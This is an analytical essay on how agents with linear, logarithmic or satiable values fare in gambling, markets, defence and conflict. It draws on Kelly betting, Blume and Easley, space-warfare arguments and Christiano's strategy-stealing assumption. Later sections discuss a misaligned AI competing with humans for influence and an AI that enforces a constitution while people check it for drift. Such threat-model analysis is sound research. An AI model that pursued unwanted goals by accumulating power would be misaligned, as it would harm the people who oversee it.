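Nick Bostrom gave an example in 2025. An agent with a linear value is indifferent between keeping what it has and staking all of it on an even chance of doubling it, because the expected result is the same. At slightly better odds, it accepts the bet. If it stakes 1,000 units with a 51% chance of winning, the expected result is 1,020 units.

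A satiable agent that needs 1,000 units and already has them gains nothing from another 1,000. If it took the bet with a 60% chance of winning, its expected degree of satisfaction would fall from 100% to 60%, and it would refuse even with a 99% chance of winning.

Suppose an agent can repeatedly make an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time. Each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average, so a linear agent stakes everything in every round. After 20 rounds, its expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times what it started with. But it loses everything unless it wins all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. In that one case it ends up about a million times richer, which accounts for the entire average.

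An agent that maximises the logarithm of its wealth stakes the fraction f that maximises

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The best f satisfies 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. In a typical run, the agent wins 12 rounds, loses 8 and ends up about 50% richer. The table shows wealth after 20 rounds as a multiple of starting wealth.

| Fraction staked each round | Average over all possible runs | Typical run (12 wins, 8 losses) |
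|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 2.19 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 4.66 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 9.65 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 38.3 | 0 |

The average result keeps rising with the stake, but the typical result peaks at a stake of 20%. An agent that stakes 40% usually ends up slightly poorer, even though every bet is in its favour. The linear agent accepts near-certain ruin without miscalculating, because it cares only about the average.

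John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1956. To make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, a gambler who wins an even-money bet with probability p should stake the fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth each time.

Few people find the rule on their own. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin, with real payouts capped at $250. They told the players that heads would come up 60% of the time. Even so, 28% went bust, and 18 players staked everything on a single flip. These players probably didn't have linear values. Many doubled their stakes after losing, and two thirds bet on tails at least once, so most of their losses came from mistakes.

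### What markets reward

In Kelly's problem the odds are fixed, whereas in a market they depend on how everyone else bets. Suppose traders can buy two kinds of ticket, one that pays out on heads and one that pays out on tails. Traders following the Kelly rule divide their money in proportion to the true probabilities, 60% on heads and 40% on tails. If each winning ticket pays double its price, this is the same as a 20% stake on heads, since a trader ends the round with 1.2 times their money after heads and 0.8 times after tails.

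Changing the prices affects all traders alike, so it doesn't alter their relative wealth. In a typical run of 20 rounds, a trader who puts 80% on heads ends up with 12% of the Kelly trader's wealth. One who avoids all risk by splitting the money equally ends up with 67%. A trader who puts everything on heads loses it all the first time tails comes up and can no longer trade.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a general version of this in 1992. According to their summary in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), a trader who saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else, and is the only one to divide investments according to the true probabilities, eventually owns everything. Robin Hanson's *Dreamtime Finance* concludes that the Kelly rule is close to the investment plan that would win an evolutionary competition. The winner behaves like an insatiable agent with logarithmic values.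 Linear agents take too much risk to compete with such an agent, and satiable agents usually take too little.

A later result by Blume and Easley (2006) seems to contradict this one. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, they proved that attitudes to risk don't affect survival if total resources stay within fixed bounds and markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on or insure against every possible event.

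As with the survival index, the worth of an extra unit changes at the same rate for equally patient traders who share the same beliefs and trade freely. If one trader's consumption dwindled to nothing, an extra unit would become worth more and more to that trader without limit. The same would have to happen for the other trader, whose consumption would then dwindle too. Both can't dwindle to nothing if the traders share a fixed supply, so neither does. The 1992 result compares traders who save the same fraction of their wealth, but here they also choose how much to save, and a cautious investor can keep up by saving more.

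This doesn't help the linear agent. The proof assumes that each further unit is worth less than the one before but never worthless, and that the worth of a further unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A bounded value such as 1 − 1/x meets these conditions, but linear values and values with a true saturation point do not.

Real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets even someone with false beliefs can win. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) give an example with two investors and an asset that doubles their money each period. One investor believes the asset triples their money, and therefore saves more. By the tenth period, the investor with correct beliefs has only 2.5% of their joint wealth, because there is no way to bet against the optimist's mistake in this market.

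Kelly bettors can also fail. In the simulated market of *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020), they usually survive for a long time, but a long rise in prices followed by a sudden drop can wipe them out. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market that new people keep entering. Prices there reflect the beliefs of people who got rich by being right in the past, while people whose beliefs are correct today haven't had time to get rich.

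### A million gamblers

A single linear agent will almost certainly lose everything within 20 rounds, but a large group of them may do very well. Suppose a million linear agents start with 1 unit each, and each bets on its own coin. After 20 rounds, about 37 of them would have any money left, with just over a million units each, or 38 million in total. A million Kelly bettors, each with its own coin, would have about 2.2 million units between them. The linear group would hold about 95% of all the wealth.

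On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2022, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a similar question about whether the richest people in the world would all be utilitarian philanthropists in the long run, since they are neutral about risk. Bankman-Fried thought this was probably partly right, and expected people who want to help the world to be over-represented among the "most and maybe least successful". The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had presented his high-risk approach as rational for someone who plans to give the money away, but withdrew its endorsement when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, reports that Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding customers. Because of the fraud, the case provides little evidence about how honest risk-takers fare.

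The economist J. Bradford DeLong and colleagues used the lucky-few argument in 1991 to explain how overconfident investors might survive as a group. Blume and Easley reply that the argument confuses two limits. If the number of gamblers goes to infinity first, some lucky ones always remain to hold the wealth. But any fixed number of gamblers will all lose their wealth eventually. After 60 rounds, the chance that even one of the million linear agents has anything left is about one in 20 million.

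Blume and Easley call the first limit a mathematical artifact because real economies contain finitely many people. But real competitions also have finitely many rounds. If a million agents face 20 large gambles before someone divides up the stars, a few lucky gamblers will own most of them, whereas after 60 gambles the cautious agents will own most of them.

The linear agents could also avoid ruin by pooling their winnings after each round and dividing them equally. Their joint wealth would then grow by almost exactly 20% a round, reaching about 56,000 times its starting value after 60 rounds. Pooling doesn't change the average, so agents who share a linear goal have no reason to object to it. Cautious agents can also spread their wealth over many coins and then safely stake nearly all of it. When risks are independent and anyone can spread them, an appetite for risk gives little advantage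 and does little harm.

None of this works if everyone bets on the same coin, because there is then a 99.996% chance that all million linear agents are bankrupt after 20 rounds, whether they pool or not. Even a small shared risk is fatal over a long enough period. If pooling removed every other danger, but each round still carried a 1% chance of a failure that wipes out everyone who staked everything, the chance of surviving 500 rounds would be less than 1%.

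Some risks are mostly independent, such as house fires, the failures of unrelated small businesses, and stray rocks hitting individual spacecraft. Others, such as financial crashes and wars, hit many owners at once. The same danger can be of either kind, depending on how people prepare for it. A design fault destroys only one ship if a thousand ships all have different designs, but it may destroy the whole fleet if they share one. Copies of a single AI system are especially exposed to shared risks because they will tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

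Linear agents are also less likely to protect themselves against shared risks, because they spread their bets only when doing so doesn't lower their expected return. If a linear agent can bet on one coin that comes up heads 61% of the time or on a million coins that each come up heads 60% of the time, it bets everything on the first coin.

### Linear agents with a limited universe

A linear agent stakes everything only while there is something left to win. Suppose it has 1 unit in a universe of a billion units. If it stakes everything each round, it must double its wealth 30 times in a row to own the universe, and its expected wealth from trying is 1.2³⁰, or about 240 units. If it stakes 20% each round instead, its wealth typically grows by 2% a round and reaches a billion units after about 1,000 rounds. After 3,000 rounds it will almost certainly have reached a billion, as long as it can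 keep making tiny bets after a bad run.

With that many rounds, the careful plan is millions of times better by the linear agent's own standards. The agent values every extra unit equally, but because it can never own more than a billion units, it faces the same problem as a satiable agent with a saturation point of a billion. It would be cautious if it were patient and had plenty of time. It has reason to be reckless if it has only a few chances to bet, or if rivals will claim the universe before slow growth pays off.

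### When satiable agents gamble and when they insure

Satiable agents aren't always careful either. Suppose an agent has 500 units and needs 1,000 for a life-saving operation, the only thing it cares about. If it can make even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning, it should make many small ones. Betting 50 units at a time gives it a 98% chance of reaching 1,000 before it runs out of money, compared with 60% if it stakes everything at once.

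If the satiable agent wins only 40% of its bets, making small bets gives it less than a 2% chance of success because the losses add up. Staking everything at once gives it a 40% chance. A linear agent would refuse such an unfavorable bet, so here the satiable agent is the more reckless of the two. This depends on the need being all or nothing. A satiable agent for whom 500 units are half as good as 1,000 would also refuse.

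The players in Haghani and Dewey's experiment also had a kind of saturation point, since winnings above $250 were worth nothing. In simulations, players who staked 10% to 20% each time had about a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Staking 40% lowered this to about 70%, and so did staking 5%, because winnings then grew too slowly for a half-hour game. Haghani and Dewey recommend staking less once the cap is in sight.

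Above the saturation point, satiable agents buy insurance. Suppose an agent has 1,200 units, needs 1,000, and faces a 1% chance of a fire that would destroy 600. The expected loss is 6 units, and a linear agent would pay no more than that to avoid it. The satiable agent would pay just over 200, because its first 200 units are worthless to it except as a reserve. A linear agent could insure it for 50 units and expect to make a profit of 44. Every such deal moves wealth from satiable to insatiable agents while making the satiable ones more secure. (The same caution can be a weakness when a rival makes threats.)

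Insurance works well against fires, which strike one customer at a time. If a single disaster strikes all the customers, the insurer may go bankrupt, and a linear insurer has little reason to keep enough in reserve to prevent this. The satiable agents would then lose their protection when they need it.

A fixed reserve also fails eventually. The economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximise their expected dividends almost surely go bankrupt. Such firms pay out everything above a fixed reserve, and a long enough run of losses can exhaust it. A satiable agent that gives away everything beyond a fixed safety margin faces the same danger if its losses have no upper limit.

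### Risks that fall on everyone

In the examples so far, gambling has ruined only the gamblers and the insurer's customers. The economist Tyler Cowen described a gamble with higher stakes in Conversations with Tyler's interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). It had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. His one caveat about the gamble was that the second Earth must be in a separate universe, because people might otherwise have settled it anyway. *Fermi Paradox and the St Petersburg Paradox* quotes the exchange as a challenge to utilitarianism.

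Playing this game for twenty rounds would raise the expected number of Earths by 49%, but leave only about a 1 in 700,000 chance that any Earth still exists. If the player lost, the billions of people who would never have agreed to play would disappear too.

Cautious agents usually gain share when reckless ones ruin themselves, but they lose this advantage when the risk is shared. Suppose ten agents are equally rich, and one adopts a technology that makes its wealth grow 5% faster per round than everyone else's but carries a 1% risk per round of destroying all ten. A linear agent would accept this gamble, since 0.99 × 1.05 is more than 1. A satiable agent that already has enough would refuse, but refusing wouldn't protect it from another agent's gamble. After 100 rounds, there is a 63% chance that nobody is left. If there are survivors, the reckless agent owns 94% of everything, because its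 share grows in every round that doesn't destroy them all.

Paul Christiano accepts that agents who don't mind the destruction of the world can use productive but risky strategies that cautious agents can't copy. But he doubts that this matters much, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are risking it by accident, but he thinks the difference is too small to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong even about the present.

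The comparison is hard to make because almost no one wants to kill everyone, while many people and institutions might accept a tiny risk of it for a large gain. If a thousand of them each took an independent risk of one in 10,000, the chance of disaster would be almost 10%. Christiano's argument also concerns only extinction, but a reckless bank or government can impose heavy losses on others without killing anyone. A cautious majority can forbid the gamble instead of copying the reckless agent to keep up, if the majority has enough power to enforce the ban.

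## Whether satiable agents must accumulate for defence

An agent that has everything it wants can still lose it to a robber, an invader or a reckless neighbour, so it has a reason to gather extra resources solely for protection. This adds little to what the agent needs if protection takes few resources, but if it takes many, a satiable agent may have to compete for them as hard as an insatiable one.

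### A reason that almost every agent has

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims, including resource acquisition, help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals will probably share them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could use the resources to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. One self-copying probe could start the harvest, which would take so few resources that even a very small gain in security would justify it.

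That example includes no rivals. Bostrom warns that the thesis may need important qualifications for an agent that could face others of similar power. Rivals give an agent more to defend against, but they may already have taken everything within reach, or may see its expansion as a threat and attack.

The longer a satiable agent wants to last, the stronger its reason to accumulate resources for defence. The machine that wanted one car to stay red had little to gain from more defences once it was 99.9% sure of success, but success had to include keeping the car red for the whole future. Suppose an agent is fully satisfied in every year it survives, and its yearly risk of destruction is 1/x, where x is the number of units of resources it holds. It can then expect to survive for 1,000 years with 1,000 units and 2,000 years with 2,000 units. If it cares about all those years equally, doubling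 its resources doubles the value it can expect, as it would for an agent with linear values.

An agent that discounts the future at 1% a year gains much less from the extra protection. With 1,000 units, its future is worth about 91% as much as a perfectly safe one, and with 2,000 units, about 95%. So a patient agent with satiable wants can have a nearly insatiable demand for defence, as long as more resources keep lowering the risk. If a danger of 0.1% a year remains however much the agent owns, its expected survival cannot exceed 1,000 years.

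### A simple model of defence

In this purely illustrative model, total resources are 1, the agent needs s to satisfy its own wants, and a single rival holds everything the agent doesn't. The agent needs kF to stop a force worth F. If k is 0.01, for example, a wall stops an army worth 100 times as much.

Suppose the rival throws everything it has into an attack. If the agent holds x, it faces a force of 1 − x, so it needs x to be at least s + k(1 − x). Solving for x gives a minimum share of

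(k + s)/(1 + k).

A rival that only wants a profit will not spend more on the attack than it can take, which is x. The agent then needs x to be at least s + kx, which gives

s/(1 − k)

when k is below 1. The table shows both shares for an agent whose own wants take one millionth of all resources.

| Cost of stopping one unit of force (k) | Share needed to withstand an all-out attack | Share needed to make attack unprofitable |
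|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |

The last column jumps at k = 1 because each further unit the agent owns gives the rival more to gain by attacking and takes at least one unit to guard. The agent is then safe only when it owns so much that the rival cannot raise a force large enough to defeat it.

This assumes that the attacker can use whatever it captures, including the defences. If the defences are worthless to anyone else, an attacker gains only s, and the agent needs s(1 + k), or four millionths when k is 3. A satiable agent that expects attacks should therefore prefer defences an attacker can't reuse, such as walls and mines, to reserves it can, such as gold.

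Such walls don't reduce the share of resources the agent needs against a rival that wants it gone. The rival might consider the agent's way of life evil on ideological grounds, seek to maximise its own power, or fear what the agent could do later. Few rivals would spend everything on removing the agent, since they would have nothing left for their other aims. If the rival is willing to spend a tenth of its resources, the agent needs about 9% of the total when k is 1 and 23% when k is 3.

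Accumulating a large stock of resources for defence can also provoke the attacks it was meant to prevent. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has some reason to remove potential threats, and a neighbour with half of all resources is a bigger potential threat than one with a millionth.

### Whether small holders are safe

In the model, being small isn't enough to make a holder safe, though people sometimes argue that a small holder isn't worth robbing. A holder with a tenth as much to steal still needs a tenth as much defence, and one with no defence is worth robbing however little it has.

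Being small does help a holder if every attack uses up a fixed amount of resources, such as those needed to cross empty space. If a raid uses up at least 5 units, nobody will raid a holder of 4 units for profit. But a fleet that survives its first raid can go on to the next holder, and a million holders of 4 units are together a large prize. If a fleet comes home with 90% of its strength, the raider loses only a tenth of a unit for each unit of force it sends, so it will send up to ten times the value of the prize. The holder then needs s/(1 − 10k), which is possible only if k is below 0.1.

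Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, give a reason for more optimism. Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight and so put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Suppose one side has 90 units and the other has 10. Each divides its units between production and fighting, and they share their joint output in proportion to how much each put into fighting. The poorer side does best by putting all 10 units into fighting, while the richer side puts in about 22. The poorer side ends up with 32% of the output.

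Durham and colleagues add that the richer side gains if conflict is decisive enough. In the example, the poorer side gets only 7% of output if the sides share it in proportion to the fourth power of their spending, so that a modest advantage in force wins nearly everything. A satiable agent also has less to fight for. It may defend its last few units as fiercely as any other agent, but it won't fight for a larger share once it has enough.

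The need to accumulate for defence also depends on who the opponents are. *The paradox of power revisited* models people who fight over resources within their group but cooperate against other groups. Less productive people have an advantage within their group because they give up less output when they make weapons. However, more productive groups can mobilise resources more easily and usually conquer the others. A contented person in a rich society may therefore be much safer than a contented society next to a richer one.

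Some poor states protect themselves by threatening to retaliate. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. The threat of retaliation can deter an attacker even when k is far above 1, since the defender doesn't have to stop the attack, but it won't deter a rival that will accept any loss.

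### Growing rivals

Defence against an all-out attack has to grow with the rival's resources. In the example of the two owners, the family still had its 1,000 units after a thousand years, while the other owner had 21 million. Even at k = 0.01, withstanding everything that owner could send would take 210,000 units. Withstanding an attack for profit would take only 1,010 in total, because the family has no more to take than before.

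A satiable agent can defend itself much better if it reinvests its surplus. The agent that spent exactly 1 unit a year always had a surplus worth 80% of its rival's wealth, so it could withstand an all-out attack at any k up to 0.8, provided it could turn investments into defences in time. The agent that spent 1% of its wealth a year had only 0.66% of its rival's wealth after 500 years, so it would be safe only if k were below about 0.007.

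Rivals can also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized the solar system's resources might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight, and could dominate the others without any military action. At k = 0.01, the others would need ten million times Earth's sunlight to withstand an attack that used all of the attacker's energy.

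*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers AI systems that work for police forces, armies and governments. Settling space may fall outside these institutions' mandates, or their leaders may oppose it. An attacker without these limits could then outgrow defenders that stay on Earth.

Patient rivals may be more dangerous in another way. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, notes that longer time horizons can lead to open conflict instead of a settlement. After a decisive victory, the winner no longer has to arm against the loser. Suppose peace requires a state to spend 10 units a year on arms, while a war would cost 500 units once and end that spending. Over ten years peace is cheaper by 400 units, but over a century war is cheaper by 500. If long-run competition favours patience, it may also favour rulers who make this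 calculation.

### Arms races, surprises and pacts

Two satiable neighbours can end up in an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. Suppose each wants arms worth 1 unit plus k times the other's arms. At k = 0.5, they stop at 2 units each, and at k = 0.9 they stop at 10. If k is 1 or more, they never reach a level at which both feel safe, so they keep buying until they run out of resources.

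An arms race happens because each side's arms threaten the other. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) separate offensive weapons from fortifications and look for a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all property is fully secure. Neighbours who build only fortifications give each other no reason to respond. But many defences can also be used to attack, such as a laser powerful enough to push an incoming rock off course.

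In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter attack. As offence gains the advantage, their welfare first falls and then partly recovers, which contradicts the common view that a shift towards offence always makes states worse off. A satiable state may benefit little from this recovery, because it gains nothing from better chances of conquest.

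Nobody can be sure that k will stay the same. Suppose it is 0.01 today, with a 10% chance that some new weapon raises it to 1. An agent with 1% of all resources is safe unless the weapon appears, while an agent with half of them is safe either way. Owning the extra 49% therefore raises an agent's chance of being safe by ten percentage points. A satiable agent would take those resources if it had to give up nothing to get them, but at most two agents can each own half. Research may be a precaution that takes far fewer resources, since an agent that discovers the weapon first has time to prepare.

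Agents can also pool their defences. Suppose ten agents each own a tenth of all resources. An agent alone against the other nine survives only if k is below 1/9. If five form a pact, they own half of all resources and can withstand the other five at any k up to 1. Satiable agents should make good partners, because a member that already has enough gains nothing by robbing its allies. But it also gains little directly by risking its resources to rescue an ally, so the pact depends on each member recognising that it could be attacked next.

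### Attack and defence between stars and galaxies

If civilisations spread through space, k will depend on physics that nobody has tested in war. Carlsmith doesn't claim expertise in the subject, but he is surprised by how confidently people say that defence will have the advantage. If they are wrong, contented civilisations couldn't protect themselves with a small part of their resources, and they might have to enter arms races with power maximisers, who wouldn't want to stop.

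The main argument for defence is that distant targets are hard to hit. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so anyone there who aims a laser at us sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by 1 metre per second at the start of those 5 million years could be 158 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it, about a thousand times the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

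A projectile can correct its course on the way, but it is slower than light. At 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Defenders who spotted it would only need to push it far enough off course to miss. An invasion fleet would have to brake before arriving, which is hard to hide, and then fight opponents who have all their industry close by.

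*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, accepts the overall conclusion but rejects several of the usual arguments for it. For example, it estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometres off course would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than a gentle nudge. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it would still take only about a millionth as much energy. Decoys, missed shots and the search for dark objects in empty space would narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

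The review's best objection is that the usual argument assumes two equal sides, which makes its conclusion circular. A defensive advantage protects a civilisation only if its enemy is not too much larger. At k = 0.01, a civilisation with one galaxy could hold off an enemy with a hundred similar galaxies but not one with a thousand.

Agents with some values can also dodge attacks more easily than agents with others. Planets and stars follow predictable paths, so an attacker can aim at them from millions of light years away. Minds that are happy to live in scattered habitats can keep moving, at some loss of efficiency and with slower communication, but people who want to keep living on Earth can't. They may need unusually many resources for defence, even if their wants take very few to satisfy.

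Defenders have less of an advantage between neighbouring stars. If an attacker fires from Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun at about 4.2 light years, its information about the target is only about eight and a half years old when the beam lands. In that time, the same change of 1 metre per second would move the habitat 270,000 kilometres, less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

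A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimates about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage. On that view, leaving power maximisers entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter still wants serious precautions while the answer is uncertain, and also raises vacuum decay, a danger that the usual comparison of attack and defence leaves out. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could set it off, no amount of private defence would help.

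*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* bases a general argument on such dangers, which also include strange matter and self-replicating machines. As humanity spreads, the number of independent groups that could cause a galactic disaster may rise to hundreds of thousands. If 100,000 settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of avoiding one for 5,000 years would be less than 1%.

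A disaster that spreads at the speed of light would eventually catch any slower probe, unless the expansion of the universe carried the probe out of reach. This weakens one response to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, which is that no disaster could reach every probe because they will by then be travelling in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light. The response is stronger when it adds that the expansion will cut off the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, but that will take 100 to 150 billion years.

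*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, calls the Hobbesian picture of war between space settlements largely flawed and warns that this picture could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

If defence has a lasting advantage, satiable agents won't need to keep accumulating, but they will need to hold some territory when ownership becomes fixed. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that the first holder of each star system could keep it indefinitely, whether they reached it first, bought it at auction or received it under an agreed plan. A satiable agent that needs one star system would be secure if it got one when the systems were first allocated. Otherwise it would have to buy one or depend on someone's generosity.

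### Three ways to escape competitive pressure

Assadi asks more generally what could stop competition from deciding how the world develops. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence.

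A world government could ban practices that help in competition but few people want. It could form by agreement or by conquest, and a sudden difference in growth rates would make conquest easier. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world GDP to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the world. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

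Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and each moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

Powers that could destroy one another find this harder, partly because they can't commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The division makes the first country stronger, so it may later demand more. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as placing large sums in escrow or jointly building "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own.

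Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for checking nuclear warheads that looked innocent but gave false results. The winning program could classify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Satiable values should make coordination easier. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity gives people more to steal but also makes them value each further dollar less. Suppose a ruler with logarithmic values could double their wealth by attacking a neighbour, but would have only 1 unit left if defeated. Starting with 1,000 units, the ruler would accept up to a 9% risk of defeat, and with a million units, less than 5%. A ruler with linear values would accept about 50% in both cases.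 Growth therefore makes peace more attractive only to rulers whose values have sufficiently diminishing returns, and Assadi warns that this feature of present human psychology could change.

With a strong defensive advantage, a group can ignore its competitors without giving up its future. Some of the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, still hunt and gather, partly because farmers elsewhere couldn't reach them for thousands of years. Their isolation protected them without any effort on their part, but they couldn't preserve it once ships improved.

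Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future, one shaped by competition. If such a future is certain when all three conditions are absent, the minimum is the probability that there is no world government, times the probability that coordination then fails too, times the probability that defence then has no strong advantage. A 50% chance at each step gives 12.5%. To get the minimum below 1% with equal chances at each step, someone would have to be more than 78% confident each time that the condition will hold. The true probability could be much higher, since even a world government might fail to stop the competition. The problem may also return whenever a civilisation meets another.

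### Law in place of private defence

Law can greatly reduce the resources each owner needs for defence. Suppose a hundred owners each have 1% of all resources, and k is 1. To withstand even one other owner, each would have to spend everything on defence, leaving nothing to live on. A shared police force that could stop any one owner would also need 1% of all resources, but each owner would contribute only a hundredth of that, or 1% of what they have.

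The police must remain stronger than anyone they may have to stop. If one owner's share of all resources grows to r, a force that can stop them requires a share kr, which the others must supply from their 1 − r. They can do so only while r is below 1/(1 + k), which is half of all resources when k is 1 and a quarter when k is 3. An owner could pass that limit by saving patiently, without stealing from anyone. A law that only punishes theft would therefore protect satiable agents only until they could no longer enforce it. To be safe, they would also need a law that limits growth, or one that takes effect automatically and no owner can switch off.

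Limits on growth could be oppressive. Carlsmith lists bans on creating power maximisers and restrictions on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military strength. He compares such measures to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Governments might use these limits to crush every newcomer, which could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of constraint, at least on power maximisers.

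Forethought describes how an advanced AI system could enforce a constitution. A government would train the system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would give the system control over the police and army, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the original system in several places, and reload one from time to time to check that its successors hadn't drifted. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all the other's military and police systems were loyal to it.

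Under such a constitution, a satiable agent might need only s and its share of the costs, however rich its neighbours became. But its safety would depend entirely on whoever wrote the constitution and built the enforcers. Forethought warns that the people most likely to become global dictators are also unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A government that could secure its power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty.

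Satiable agents whose share of wealth is falling have the most influence over the law at the beginning. The agent that spends 1% of its wealth a year starts with half of its and its rival's combined wealth, but has 27% after one century and less than 1% after five centuries. If votes follow wealth, it should try to settle the constitution in the first few decades. It would also need a way to inspect the enforcers afterwards, because by then it would be far too weak to replace them.

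## Copying the strategy of an insatiable rival

Satiable agents that can't rely on law or strong defences may still be able to keep up with an insatiable rival by copying how it gains influence and deciding later what to use that influence for. People who write about advanced AI call this strategy stealing, a term from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that method as if playing second, but both players can't win.

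### Ninety-nine copies of one rival

In 2019, Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose an AI system with unwanted goals controls 1% of all resources, and people with equally capable AI systems control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the rival, and each group could copy the way the rival invests, builds and negotiates. The rival and the 99 groups would then differ only in how they eventually use what they gain. Each should expect about 1% of the influence over the future, so people should keep 99%. Christiano is concerned with flexible influence, meaning resources and power that people can decide how to use later.

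The argument relies on a theorem Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, the players' shares of a prize always add up to 1, and the rules treat all players alike. If a coalition contains at least 99% of the players and knows its opponents' strategy, it can secure at least 99% of the prize on average. It splits into 99 teams the size of the opposing side, and each team independently chooses its moves using the opponents' strategy. All 100 teams, including the opponents, then have the same expected share.

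A minority can't use this trick, because it is too small to form even one copy of the majority, and it may end up with almost nothing. In another of Taylor's games, every player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number, each outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Satiable agents whose share is falling therefore have the most to gain from strategy stealing while they still hold more than half of all resources between them.

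Even a majority can get less than its proportional share if it doesn't divide evenly into copies of its opponents, as a reader of Taylor's post pointed out. In one five-player game, each player chooses red or blue, and the smaller group splits the prize. If two players team up and choose one colour each, the other three can get at most half the prize, although they are 60% of the players.

Real competition differs from these games in other ways. A rival may hide what it is doing, and the prize isn't fixed, since a war can destroy much of it. Taylor adds that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so a farmer can't copy a shipowner move for move. The farmer would have to copy the shipowner's general method for turning circumstances into resources, and it isn't obvious how to infer that method from the shipowner's behaviour.

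Christiano accepts that there is no clean argument for the assumption, but he treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, it may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals with measurable results, such as profit, than ones that pursue what people really want. People also have to stay alive and sane, a burden that a rival without human members doesn't have. Some readers thought the exceptions were so serious that he should have abandoned the assumption.

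### Wanting things besides influence

One of the eleven exceptions, "other preferences", applies directly to satiable agents. People want to live well now as well as influence the distant future, and the resources they use to live well are no longer available for copying the rival.

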